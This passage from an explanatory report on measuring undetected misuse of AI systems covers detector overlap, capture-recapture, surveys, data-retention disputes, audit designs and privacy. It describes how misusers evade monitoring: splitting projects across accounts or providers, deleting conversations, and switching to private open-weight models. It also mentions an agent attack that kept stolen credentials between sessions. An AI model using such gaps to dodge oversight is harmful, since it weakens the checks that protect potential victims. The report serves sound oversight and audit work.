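Counting the cases that at least one detector found gives 8,000, which is only a lower limit because both detectors missed another 2,000. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between the detectors to estimate the total, but it would give 6,000 × 7,500 / 5,500, or about 8,200, still well below the true 10,000. Developers often train a new detector on cases the old one caught, which makes the two even more likely to miss the same cases.

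If a third detector added another 1,000 cases, the provider would know that the estimate of 8,000 had been far too low. If it added only 20, few cases might be left to find, or all three detectors might have the same weakness.

Both detectors should run on the same conversations. As with any comparison over time, reviewers should apply the policy in force when those conversations took place.

Estimates made by different methods are hard to compare, as OpenAI's published figures on how often its models give harmful answers show. OpenAI takes stored conversations, has a new model rewrite the last answer, and labels the results automatically. This measures the model's behaviour rather than users' misuse, but the difficulty is the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) implies that about 47 in 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. Four months later, after significant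 changes to the process, the estimate for GPT-5.6 was 8.6 in 100,000. Some of that drop may be due to the new method. To compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran both models through the same process.

### Working back from harms

Epidemiologists could estimate infections by dividing deaths by a known infection fatality ratio. At a ratio of 0.68%, for example, 1,000 deaths imply about 147,000 infections a few weeks earlier. The equivalent for AI misuse is

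acts of misuse = harms / harm per act

On the example platform, dividing the 30 known harms by the true harm per act, 0.3%, gives 10,000 acts. This calculation is circular, because the 0.3% came from dividing 30 by 10,000. A provider that knew only its 6,000 confirmed cases would calculate 0.5% and get back 6,000, however many cases it had missed.

To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to measure harm per act separately, by following a representative sample of cases and counting how many led to harm. If the rate were 0.3%, estimating it to within about 50% of its value would require roughly 5,000 cases. The sample would also have to include misuse that the provider normally misses, and researchers would have to find out what happened after each conversation ended.

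No AI harm appears to have such a figure. The closest evidence comes from experiments on whether AI helps people do something dangerous. OpenAI discusses a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. Among those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed a series of tasks modelling virus production, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. A pooled estimate put the benefit at about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial could not establish whether AI helped. Even a clear answer would not have given the harm per act, because the participants were volunteers, not people planning an attack.

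A rough maximum for harm per act could still give a lower limit on misuse. If no more than 1% of acts lead to harm, then 30 harms imply at least about 3,000 acts. This limit doesn't help on the example platform, where reviewers have already confirmed 6,000 acts, but it could help with a kind of misuse that the provider rarely catches. The number of confirmed acts can also show that an estimate of harm per act is too high. If someone claimed that exactly 1% of acts lead to harm, 30 harms would imply only 3,000 acts, fewer than reviewers have confirmed. Either the claim would be wrong or people would have missed at least half of the harms.

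### Asking victims and users

Governments run crime surveys because police records contain only the crimes that people report. In England and Wales, such surveys have found that victims report fewer than one in seven frauds to the authorities. A similar survey could reveal AI-related harms that never reached a provider or an incident database.

But victims usually don't know whether a fraudster used AI, let alone which company's model it was. One platform's share of the harm is also too small for a survey to detect. If the example platform's 30 harms a month are frauds against different people in a country of 50 million adults, a survey asking 35,000 of those adults about the past year would have only a 22% chance of including any of the victims.

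A provider could instead ask users whether they have misused its system. Many would lie, so it might use randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. Each person privately draws a card. With probability q it reads "I have misused the system", and otherwise it reads "I have not misused the system". The person answers yes or no without revealing the card, so a yes doesn't identify anyone as a misuser. If a share m of users have misused the system, then

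share answering yes = q × m + (1 − q) × (1 − m)

and therefore

m = (share answering yes + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

The random cards protect users, but they also add noise. Suppose the platform's 10,000 cases come from 1,000 of its 10 million accounts, so that 1 user in 10,000 is a misuser. The provider surveys 10,000 users with q set at 75%. If none were misusers, about 2,500 people would answer yes. At the true rate, the expected number is 2,500.5. Chance alone moves the result by about 85 people in either direction, so the survey couldn't detect a difference of half a person.

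The 95% margin for m is about 1.7 percentage points, or 170 times the true rate. To reduce the margin to half the true rate, the provider would have to survey more than a billion people. Asking people directly would require about 154,000 respondents, assuming everyone told the truth.

A few wrong answers would also distort these estimates. If 1% of respondents always said no, whatever was on their card, the estimate would fall by about half a percentage point, to below zero. In a direct survey, if 1 person in 1,000 said yes as a joke or by mistake, false admissions would outnumber real ones by ten to one.

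Something like this may have happened with surveys of gun use in the United States. In the 1990s, Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz surveyed about 5,000 adults and estimated that Americans used guns in self-defence 2.5 million times a year. The government's much larger crime survey implied a figure of around 100,000. David Hemenway argued that a small share of false positives could explain most of the higher estimate. (The government survey put the question only to people who had reported a crime, so its figure may have been too low.)

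Surveys are more useful for measuring common behaviour. If 10% of users had broken a particular rule, a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points would be good enough for many purposes. Surveys can also reach people who use other companies' models, whose conversations the provider never sees.

### What each route can bound

| Route | What it can bound | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | The detection rate for the kinds of misuse in the test set | Real misuse may be better disguised |
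| Capture-recapture | Total misuse, usually from below: 7,500 cases in the example with an overlap of 400 | Both detectors may miss the same cases |
| Newer detector on old logs | Total misuse from below (8,000 cases) and the old detection rate from above (75%) | Cases that every detector misses stay hidden |
| Working back from harms | Total misuse from below, given a maximum for harm per act: 3,000 acts at 1% | Nobody has measured harm per act |
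| Victim surveys | The total amount of a common crime, with or without AI | Victims rarely know whether AI was involved |
| Randomised response | The share of users who misuse the system, to within about 1.7 points with 10,000 respondents | Noise hides anything rare |

Confirmed cases from a newer detector are the strongest evidence that an audit found too little misuse. If an audit put the total at no more than 7,000 cases and reviewers then confirmed 8,000, the audit must have been wrong, unless the reviewers were mistaken or used a different definition. The other routes can only raise doubts, because their disagreement with the audit could come from an unrealistic test set or from two detectors that aren't independent.

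None of these routes can show that misuse is as rare as a provider might hope. Planted cases and capture-recapture give an upper limit on misuse only if the provider assumes that undetected misuse resembles the misuse it already knows about. Randomised response gives an upper limit that is far too high to be useful. For a tighter limit, people still have to read a large random sample of unflagged conversations.

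## Misuse that the logs do not contain

An audit of a provider's logs, however large, can only count misuse that left a record there. Under some business contracts, the provider keeps none of the customer's conversations, and providers delete many other records within weeks. A user can also split one harmful project among several accounts or companies, or run a downloaded model on a private computer. Misuse hidden in these ways belongs in the total, but a sample from one company's logs will miss it.

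### Records that disappear before anyone samples them

Anthropic deletes unflagged business conversations with its most capable models after 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It may keep flagged ones for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*, so the conversations that remain after a month are mostly flagged ones.

On the example platform, the same rules would preserve 50,000 flagged conversations and delete the other 99.95 million, including all 4,000 missed cases. An auditor who sampled that archive would conclude that the system had caught all the misuse. A newer detector could recheck the old flags but couldn't find any misuse the old system had missed.

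The auditor therefore has to draw the sample before the deletion date. An auditor who waits until the end of a 31-day month will have lost the first day's conversations. Sampling a fixed share each day avoids this, but reviewers must finish each day's sample within 30 days or get permission to keep it longer.

Users also delete conversations, and people who misuse the system have more reason to do so. On Claude's business plans, the organisation chooses how long to keep chats, but users can delete them sooner. If users deleted half of all misuse before the auditor drew the sample, but only 1% of innocent conversations, prevalence in the remaining log would be about 0.005%, half the true figure.

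### Misuse divided into innocent-looking parts

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could come from a security engineer, but together they might suggest that the person is preparing an attack.

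A random sample of conversations will almost never include two parts of the same project. If a project is spread over 20 conversations, a sample of 100,000 from the example platform has about a 2% chance of including one of them and a 1 in 5,000 chance of including two or more. A reviewer who sees only one part will probably label it innocent, which is correct by the platform's definition.

Reviewers could read the rest of the account's history, if the provider still has it. With ten conversations per account, they would have ten times as much to read, and they would still miss the rest of a project spread over several accounts. Automated agents can also spread an operation over many sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen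 credentials between sessions.

If someone splits a harmful project between AI providers, no provider has the whole project in its logs. Two providers could each audit their logs perfectly and correctly find no misuse in their own conversations.

### The 2026 dispute over business conversations

Business traffic may be the largest gap in a provider's logs. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after answering. Software still checks each request as it arrives, and Anthropic keeps the results of those checks but not the conversations.

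On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this arrangement for its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days on every platform that offered the models, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Consumer plans didn't change, since Anthropic already kept those conversations. In a risk report that Axios quotes, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

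Many customers objected to the data retention requirement. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a firm that let Anthropic hold its data would have had to notify its own customers and rework contracts. These firms generally accepted monitoring, but many had to follow rules about who may see legal or medical material.

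On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI's staff can't read a flagged conversation unless the customer chooses to share it. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review. The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

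Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores conversations in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of these conversations for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and sends flags directly to the customer. Anthropic hasn't published the length of the window, so outsiders can't tell how spread out misuse could be and still be detected. The June rule still applied to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

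Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends that temporary offer to Fable 5.2, which came under the 30-day rule on 9 November. Anthropic still checked these customers' individual requests but had no stored conversations to search for longer patterns.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. Its alerts contain no prompts or responses, and Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's nor the cloud companies' staff can read the conversations.

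### Who can read a random unflagged conversation

To audit for missed misuse, someone has to read unflagged conversations. The table shows who could do that under each arrangement. The OpenAI entries are based on OpenAI's current developer documentation.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who can read a random unflagged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default for developers | OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI, if it chose to sample its logs |
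| Zero data retention, either company | The provider keeps no copy | Only the customer, if it kept a copy |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or a cloud company | No Anthropic staff by default, but approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | Only the customer, if it kept a copy |
| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | The customer | The customer |
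| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | OpenAI, encrypted | The customer, from its own records; OpenAI staff only if the law requires it |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage and fully automated review | The customer's cloud account | The customer |

Anthropic gives a flag as one example of what can start the controlled process under its 30-day rule. That wording doesn't rule out a random audit, though Anthropic doesn't mention one. Anthropic's staff can't run such an audit for customers who move to the new safeguards.

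Unlike a provider with ordinary logs, one that receives only alerts can't read a sample of its flags to check whether they are right. It can count them, but it doesn't know their precision unless customers report back. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says OpenAI's approach leaves the case with the customer and the alert with the vendor.

Software can still read the unflagged conversations, so a provider could have a second model label a random sample and return only the totals. OpenAI already allows something similar for its Decisions API, where it may keep "a sample of requests" for automated safety review. OpenAI doesn't explain in its documentation how it chooses the sample.

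An automated audit would have the labelling problem described earlier. If the model wrongly marks 0.1% of innocent conversations, a sample of 100,000 unflagged ones will contain about 100 false positives and only about 4 real cases. Nobody at the provider could read the conversations to tell the real cases from the false positives.

Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and remote attestation, which proves what software a distant computer is running, can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. These tools could show that a program had drawn its sample at random and released only totals, but not that its labels were correct.

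### Could customers run the sample themselves?

Customers have the text, and their staff often already have clearance to read it. OpenAI requires customers with zero retention to ensure that their users follow its policies, so asking them to check a sample would not be a large step.

A single customer would learn little from sampling its own conversations. At the example platform's prevalence, a bank with 200,000 conversations a month would have about 20 cases of misuse, and a sample of 1,000 conversations would probably contain none.

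A group of customers could make a much better estimate. If 100 customers of that size each read 1,000 random unflagged conversations, they would review 100,000 out of 20 million. At two minutes per review, each customer would spend about 33 hours. If the flagging system missed misuse in these conversations as often as on the rest of the platform, they would find about four cases. Since they would have reviewed one in 200 conversations, four cases would imply about 800 missed cases in total, with a 95% interval from about 220 to 2,050.

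The estimate would cover only the customers who took part, and those with good security might be the most willing to do so. Taking a larger sample from these volunteers wouldn't correct for the customers who declined, just as a larger COVID-19 survey wouldn't correct for the people who ignored it. A customer might also hesitate to report that its employees had misused the system or that someone had stolen its credentials. If the customer itself were misusing the system, it would control all the evidence.

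Customers would also need to follow the same rules. Anthropic's system lets them set their own retention periods, as The Stack notes, so one might delete conversations that another still had. A bank's security team might accept requests that another firm's reviewers would count as misuse. The provider could supply a common definition and a program that draws the sample, and could plant known cases to test the reviewers, but it would still have to trust the totals customers sent back.

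### Models that anyone can download

Some misuse is not in any log held by a provider or a business customer. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy privately. Companies that host these models for others could keep logs, but the developer gets no record of what people ask a model on their own computers. Download counts don't help much in estimating this use, since one copy might serve thousands of people or nobody.

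The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. They can still be harmful, because they can do much of what the best closed models could do months earlier. Their developers also can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

Closed providers' logs probably miss more of some kinds of misuse than of others. They may contain only a small part of fraudulent email writing, which doesn't require the best model available. People attempting a very difficult cyberattack have more reason to use a closed model, whose provider may keep a log. But if open models stay only some months behind, they will soon be able to do the tasks that now require a closed model.

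### How much the unseen traffic could change the total

Suppose auditors can sample 80% of the example platform's conversations and find that 0.01% of those are misuse. If s is the share of traffic they can't sample, p is prevalence in the part they can sample and u is prevalence in the rest, then

overall prevalence = (1 − s) × p + s × u

With s = 20% and p = 0.01%, the first part is 0.008%. If none of the unseen traffic is misuse, the total is at its lower limit of 0.008%, or 8,000 cases. If all of it is misuse, the total is at its upper limit of about 20%, or 20 million cases. The upper limit is implausible, but it cannot be ruled out from the sampled logs.

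A cap on u narrows the range enough to make it useful. If misuse is at most ten times as common in the unseen traffic as in the logged traffic, u is at most 0.1% and the upper limit is 0.008% + 0.02% = 0.028%, or 28,000 cases.

| Share of traffic outside the frame | Lower limit | Upper limit, cap of 10 times | Upper limit, cap of 100 times | Upper limit, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0095% | 0.0145% | 0.06% | 5% |
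| 20% | 0.008% | 0.028% | 0.21% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.005% | 0.055% | 0.51% | 50% |

These limits hold only if the 0.01% is exact. If it came from 10 cases in 100,000 conversations, its 95% interval would run from about 0.005% to 0.018%. If 20% of traffic is unseen and its misuse rate is at most 10 times the logged rate, the range for all traffic would widen to about 0.004% to 0.05%.

The detection rate is uncertain too. A system that catches 4,800 of the 8,000 cases in the sampled traffic has a detection rate of 60% there. If the unseen traffic contains another 20,000 cases and the system catches none of them, its overall detection rate is 17%.

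All of this applies to one provider that knows how many conversations it handled. For AI misuse as a whole, nobody knows how much use happens on private machines, so even s is unknown.

### What evidence could justify a cap

Sampled traffic alone can't justify an upper limit on misuse, because the unseen traffic may differ from it. Businesses often need approval to get zero retention, which may keep out some people planning misuse, but they also have a reason to seek a service without logs. Anthropic has also seen misuse through stolen business credentials.

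A provider could check whether its software flags conversations it doesn't keep more often than those it does. Anthropic could do this because it keeps classifier results even where it keeps no conversations. But false flags hide much of the difference in misuse. On the example platform, the system flags 0.05% of conversations, mostly by mistake. If misuse were ten times as common, the flag rate would only about double, to 0.104%.

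A flag rate well below that would support a cap of 10 times, provided the classifiers work equally well on both kinds of traffic. If they made half as many false flags on the unseen conversations, an unchanged flag rate of 0.05% would mean misuse was almost five times as common there.

Random reviews by customers would be better evidence, and setting an upper limit on the misuse rate takes relatively few conversations. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in 3,000 conversations drawn at random from all the unseen traffic gives an upper limit of 0.1%, ten times the sampled rate. A hundred customers with equal traffic could each supply 30 of these conversations. If the true rate were the same as the sampled rate, 0.01%, the chance of finding no misuse would be 74%. This limit holds only if reviewers recognise all misuse. If they recognised only half, it would be 0.2%.

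Changes in retention rules could also help, because when a customer switches from zero retention to 30-day storage, the provider can use software to measure misuse in traffic it previously couldn't store. Some of Anthropic's customers presumably made that switch in June to use Fable 5. But those who refused may have been different, and those who accepted knew that Anthropic had started keeping their conversations.

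### When misuse moves elsewhere

People who know they are being watched may behave differently or switch to another AI system. This makes a fall in measured misuse hard to interpret, even if the audit is accurate.

If the example platform announces stricter monitoring and its audited total falls from 10,000 cases to 6,000, the provider could report a 40% reduction. But if 3,000 of the missing cases moved to other companies or private machines, total misuse fell by only 1,000, or 10%, and by less if some of those 1,000 cases are still on the platform in a form that reviewers no longer recognise. The provider's logs would look the same whether the 3,000 cases had stopped or moved elsewhere.

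Misuse can also move from one of a company's models to another. The 30-day rule covers only certain Claude models, and customers with zero retention can keep using older ones on their previous terms. If misuse of the newest models declines, Anthropic would need to check whether misuse of the older ones has risen, which it can't fully do where it keeps no conversations.

Comparing kinds of misuse would give some evidence of whether people stopped or moved to other models. If the fall is mostly in tasks that open-weight models do well, displacement is a likely explanation. If misuse that requires the strongest closed models falls just as much, the monitoring may have stopped some people, although they could also have moved to another closed provider. For a common crime such as fraud, a victim survey could show whether the total changed, whatever tools the criminals used.

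Monitoring can reduce harm even if it drives some misuse to other models. Someone who has to switch to a weaker model may do less harm, and some people won't bother to switch. But a provider needs evidence from outside its own logs to show that it has reduced misuse overall.

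## Who could run the audit and what it should publish

If a provider announces that it catches 60% of misuse, an outsider can't judge the claim without knowing how the provider defined misuse and how it drew and labelled its sample. Even then, the outsider may still have to trust the labels. Social media companies have dealt with this problem for years, and both Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, have had outsiders examine their figures.

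### How social media companies report prevalence

For each policy area, Meta publishes a 95% range for the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. For example, its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026.

Meta also publishes a "proactive rate", the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. For hate speech, this rose from 23.6% to over 97%. Meta acknowledges in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the rate doesn't measure what it missed. If users had reported 180 of the example platform's 6,000 correctly flagged cases before the platform found them, its proactive rate would be 97%, but its detection rate would still be 60%.

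Meta's prevalence figures don't give a detection rate either. Wei and colleagues point out that dividing removals by total violations gives recall, but the two have to be in the same units. In the last quarter of 2021, Meta acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook, and hate speech made up 0.02% to 0.03% of views. Nobody outside the company can tell how many posts those views represent.

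Error rates can also look very different depending on the denominator. Meta announced in March 2026 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced in a quarter. Its next report put its enforcement precision on Facebook at about 91%, which means about 9% of its actions there were mistakes. These figures can both be right because most content is never subject to enforcement. On the example platform, wrong flags affect 0.044% of conversations but make up 88% of flags.

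YouTube publishes a "violative view rate", the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Google's *Transparency Report* gives a rate of 0.63% to 0.72% for late 2017 and 0.08% to 0.09% for late 2024. These intervals allow for chance in the sampling but not for reviewers' mistakes, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. If reviewers wrongly marked one acceptable view in 5,000, those mistakes would account for almost a quarter of the 2024 rate.

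The rate fell from about 0.20% to 0.10% between the second and third quarters of 2021, which is far too large a drop to be chance. YouTube may have become better at removing videos, or changed its rules or methods. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of changes to the figures, has no entry for 2021.

By contrast, Dobi and colleagues explain Pinterest's method in enough detail for others to copy, but the company keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check the results.

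| | Prevalence | Sample size | Interval | Labelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Published by policy area | Not in its description of the method | 95%, or an upper limit for rare violations | Acknowledged, but no error rate given |
| YouTube | Published for all policies together, without spam or livestreams | About 4,000 views a day in 2021 | 95%, for sampling error only | Left out of the interval |
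| Pinterest | Confidential | 10,000 to 100,000 items a day | Formula published | Correction method published, with error rates relative to a human reviewer |

### What the outside reviewers checked

The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021. Its opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). EY agreed that Meta had suitable controls and had calculated the figures according to Meta's own criteria. It gave no opinion on whether reviewers had labelled content correctly, or on the appendix in which Meta describes its methods. Meta states in that appendix that at least two people review every sampled item, but in its current description it states only that two people "may" do so.

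*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) is a review of YouTube's method that Google commissioned and paid for. Barnett, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, read internal documents, interviewed staff and concluded that the method was statistically sound. Barnett had no access to the underlying data or code and did not evaluate the quality of the reviewers' work, but judged from the procedures YouTube had described that labelling mistakes were unlikely to be common.

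Barnett also tested the design on invented data in which 0.2% of views broke the rules. With 4,000 sampled views, one day's estimate was typically off by 0.054 percentage points. Averaging 91 days gives a margin of about 0.011 points, close to the 0.010 that YouTube published.

A similar effort would be useful for AI misuse. If the example platform's reviewers read 4,000 unflagged conversations a day for a quarter, they would find about 15 missed cases. The provider could then estimate its detection rate at between about 47% and 72%. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about 30 full-time reviewers.

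But neither EY's examination nor Barnett's would have caught a labeller that overlooks disguised misuse. In the earlier example, a labeller that recognised only a quarter of unflagged cases raised the apparent detection rate from 60% to 84%, which could happen even if the audit's sampling and arithmetic were perfect.

An outside auditor has to look at the conversations to find such errors. Suppose the provider's reviewers find four missed cases among 100,000 unflagged conversations and overlook four more. The provider would then estimate a detection rate of 60% when the true rate is about 43%. If the auditor relabels 10,000 of the conversations that reviewers marked innocent, the auditor has only a 34% chance of finding even one of the overlooked cases. For a 90% chance, the auditor would have to relabel about 44,000.

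The auditor could much more cheaply hide 100 disguised cases of misuse in the sample and count how many the reviewers recognise. This would at least expose reviewers who miss a large share of them.

### Companies that look harder can appear worse

In late 2025, Instagram's measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to improvements in its reviewers' training and procedures, which changed how they labelled the samples. Someone who saw only the figures would think that this content had become about 50% more common. YouTube's rate also rose slightly in 2025 because the company tightened its gambling policy.

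Counts of caught misuse create the same problem. Suppose two AI providers each have 10,000 cases of misuse a month, and one catches 6,000 while the other catches 9,000. The second reports 50% more misuse, although it misses only a quarter as much.

One solution is to compare companies by the upper limit on the misuse they missed. A company that reads 10,000 unflagged conversations and finds no misuse would have to report that it may have missed up to 30,000 cases. If it reads 100,000 and finds four cases, the limit falls to about 10,200, so the larger audit makes the company look better.

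This doesn't remove the incentive to label carelessly, because reviewers who overlook misuse also lower the limit. A provider should therefore publish both the limit and the share of planted cases that its reviewers recognised. Rules that apply to all providers would also help, since a company that audits voluntarily risks unfavourable comparisons with competitors that publish nothing.

### Three ways to run the audit

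The provider could run the audit alone, give an outside auditor access to its logs, or have customers' staff review their own organisations' conversations. The table assumes 102,000 reviews of two minutes each.

| | Provider alone | Outside auditor with log access | Reviewers inside customer organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All the conversations it stores | The same logs, if the provider agrees | Their own conversations, including any that the provider doesn't store |
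| Cost | About 3,400 hours | About 3,400 hours, plus vetting and training | About 34 hours each for 100 customers, plus coordination |
| Independence | None | Limited if the provider chooses and pays the auditor | Independent of the provider, but judging their own colleagues |
| Incentive | To report little missed misuse | To keep the client, but also to protect its reputation | To avoid exposing their own organisation |

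AI companies mostly study misuse on their own. Anthropic describes how its investigators work but doesn't give an overall misuse rate. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-leads the AI Observatory, told Guo that no independent source exists to corroborate what companies publish about how people use their products.

An AI provider is well placed to audit itself because it knows its systems and its staff already handle sensitive conversations. But it would also choose the definition of misuse, the sample and the reviewers, and could decide not to publish a bad result.

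An outside auditor can limit these choices without doing all the work. The provider could finalise its list of conversations before the auditor supplies the random numbers that determine the sample, so that the provider can't pick a convenient one. The auditor could also plant test cases, relabel all the positives and check the calculations, while the provider's staff do most of the reading. This would probably be the best arrangement for ordinary traffic, as long as the provider has to publish the result whatever it is.

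Customer reviewers are most useful where the provider doesn't keep the text. An outside auditor could plant the test cases in the reviewers' samples too, but would struggle to detect a customer that deliberately hid real cases.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to estimate prevalence. Its requirement to report "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation was so vague that Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies could choose whichever measure made them look best.

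The reporting template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) leaves less room for this. Companies must report accuracy, precision and recall for each automated system and explain how they calculated them. They must also publish a measure of exposure to illegal or prohibited content, such as its share of all views. Reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to follow the template in full, according to Maynard's *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data*.

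The template doesn't require a sample size or a confidence interval for the exposure measure. It also defines recall in terms of "automatically removed content", which is confusing because recall depends on how much the system failed to remove. For a chatbot, the share of conversations would be a more natural measure than the share of views, because usually only one person sees each answer.

California's main law on advanced AI, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires much less information about misuse. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but they don't have to estimate how common misuse is.

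The incident reports won't fill this gap, because the law covers only very serious events. A catastrophic risk, for example, must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Ten thousand separate frauds would not count, whatever they cost in total. From 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but these too will cover only known cases.

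New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also rely on safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, and companies that joined the White House accord of September 2026 have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. However, an auditor can check whether a company follows its safety framework without reading any unflagged conversations, so these audits will produce a misuse rate only if the framework or the audit standard requires one.

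### Reading innocent people's conversations

A random audit intrudes on the privacy of many people who have done nothing wrong. On the example platform, reviewers read about 10,000 random conversations for each case of misuse they find. To find one case that the flagging system missed, they read about 25,000 unflagged conversations.

Some of these conversations will be very personal. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a random sample of 100,000 messages would include about 50 such messages.

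If reviewers sample 100,000 of the example platform's 100 million conversations each month, each conversation has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being read. But someone who has ten conversations a month would have about an 11% chance of having at least one read within a year.

Social media is a weak precedent here because conversations with an AI system are more like private messages than public posts. YouTube's reviewers watch videos that people have uploaded for others to see, and Meta leaves private Messenger and Instagram conversations out of its prevalence estimates.

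A provider can reduce the intrusion by having a model label the sample, so that people read only what it marks as misuse. Dobi and colleagues report that using a model also cut Pinterest's labelling costs more than tenfold. Software could instead label the sample and release only totals, which would be more private. The table shows how each approach would affect an audit of 100,000 unflagged conversations, of which 4,000 are misuse, if the model recognises 90% of misuse and wrongly marks 0.1% of innocent conversations.

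| Method | Conversations people read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People read the whole sample | 100,000 | About 4,000 missed cases, with an interval of 1,100 to 10,200 |
| People check only what the model marks | About 104 | About 3,600 on average, or 1,000 if the model recognises only a quarter of unflagged misuse |
| Software releases only totals | None | About 4,000 after correction, but with a margin of about 22,000 either way |

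When only totals are available, false positives hide almost all the information about missed misuse. Even the margin of 22,000 assumes that the provider knows the model's false positive rate exactly. Having people check about 100 conversations makes the result far more useful, though they still won't see any misuse the model overlooked.

Removing names and other identifying details before people read a conversation also protects users, but it can remove evidence of misuse. If a user asks for a message that poses as a particular bank, the bank's name may show that the request is fraudulent. If redaction turned a fifth of the example platform's clear cases into unclear ones, the main estimate would fall from 0.01% to 0.008%, while the total including unclear cases would stay at 0.015%. Publishing both figures would make the lower estimate less misleading, and an approved reviewer could look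 at the original text of the unclear cases.

For most audits, the best compromise is probably to have people check redacted versions of everything the model marks, along with a small random sample of what it clears. If they read 1,000 cleared conversations a month, the chance of their reading any particular innocent conversation would be about 1 in 100,000. The sample would reveal whether the model had failed badly on common kinds of misuse, but not whether it had missed a few rare cases.

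### A reporting checklist

A published estimate should include enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculation. The example below uses the audit of 2,000 flagged and 100,000 unflagged conversations, with people reading the whole sample.

| Item | What the example platform would publish |
|---|---|
| Definition | Conversations in which a user attempts something the usage policy prohibits, whether or not the model helps; about 5,000 unclear conversations counted separately |
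| Period | 1 to 30 June |
| Sampling frame | All 100 million conversations, across every product and plan |
| Excluded share | None in this example; a real provider would list conversations it didn't store and ones that users deleted before sampling |
| Flagged conversations | 50,000 in total, 2,000 reviewed, 240 cases found |
| Unflagged conversations | 99,950,000 in total, 100,000 reviewed, 4 cases found |
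| Labelling errors | A second panel confirmed all 244 cases; reviewers recognised all 100 planted cases, so they probably miss no more than 3% of similar ones |
| Prevalence | 0.01%, with an interval of about 0.007% to 0.016% |
| Detection rate | 60%, with an interval of about 37% to 85% |
| Versions | Flagging system 4.2, usage policy of 1 June, reviewer instructions 3 |

A reader can work out from the two rows of sample counts that the audit implies 6,000 caught cases and about 4,000 missed ones. The intervals cover only sampling error, so the provider should say so and publish the labelling results beside them.

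The versions matter because a change in any of them can look like a change in misuse. Meta could have tested for this on Instagram by having its retrained reviewers relabel a sample from the previous quarter. If they had also found a prevalence of about 0.10% in that sample, the retraining would explain the whole rise.
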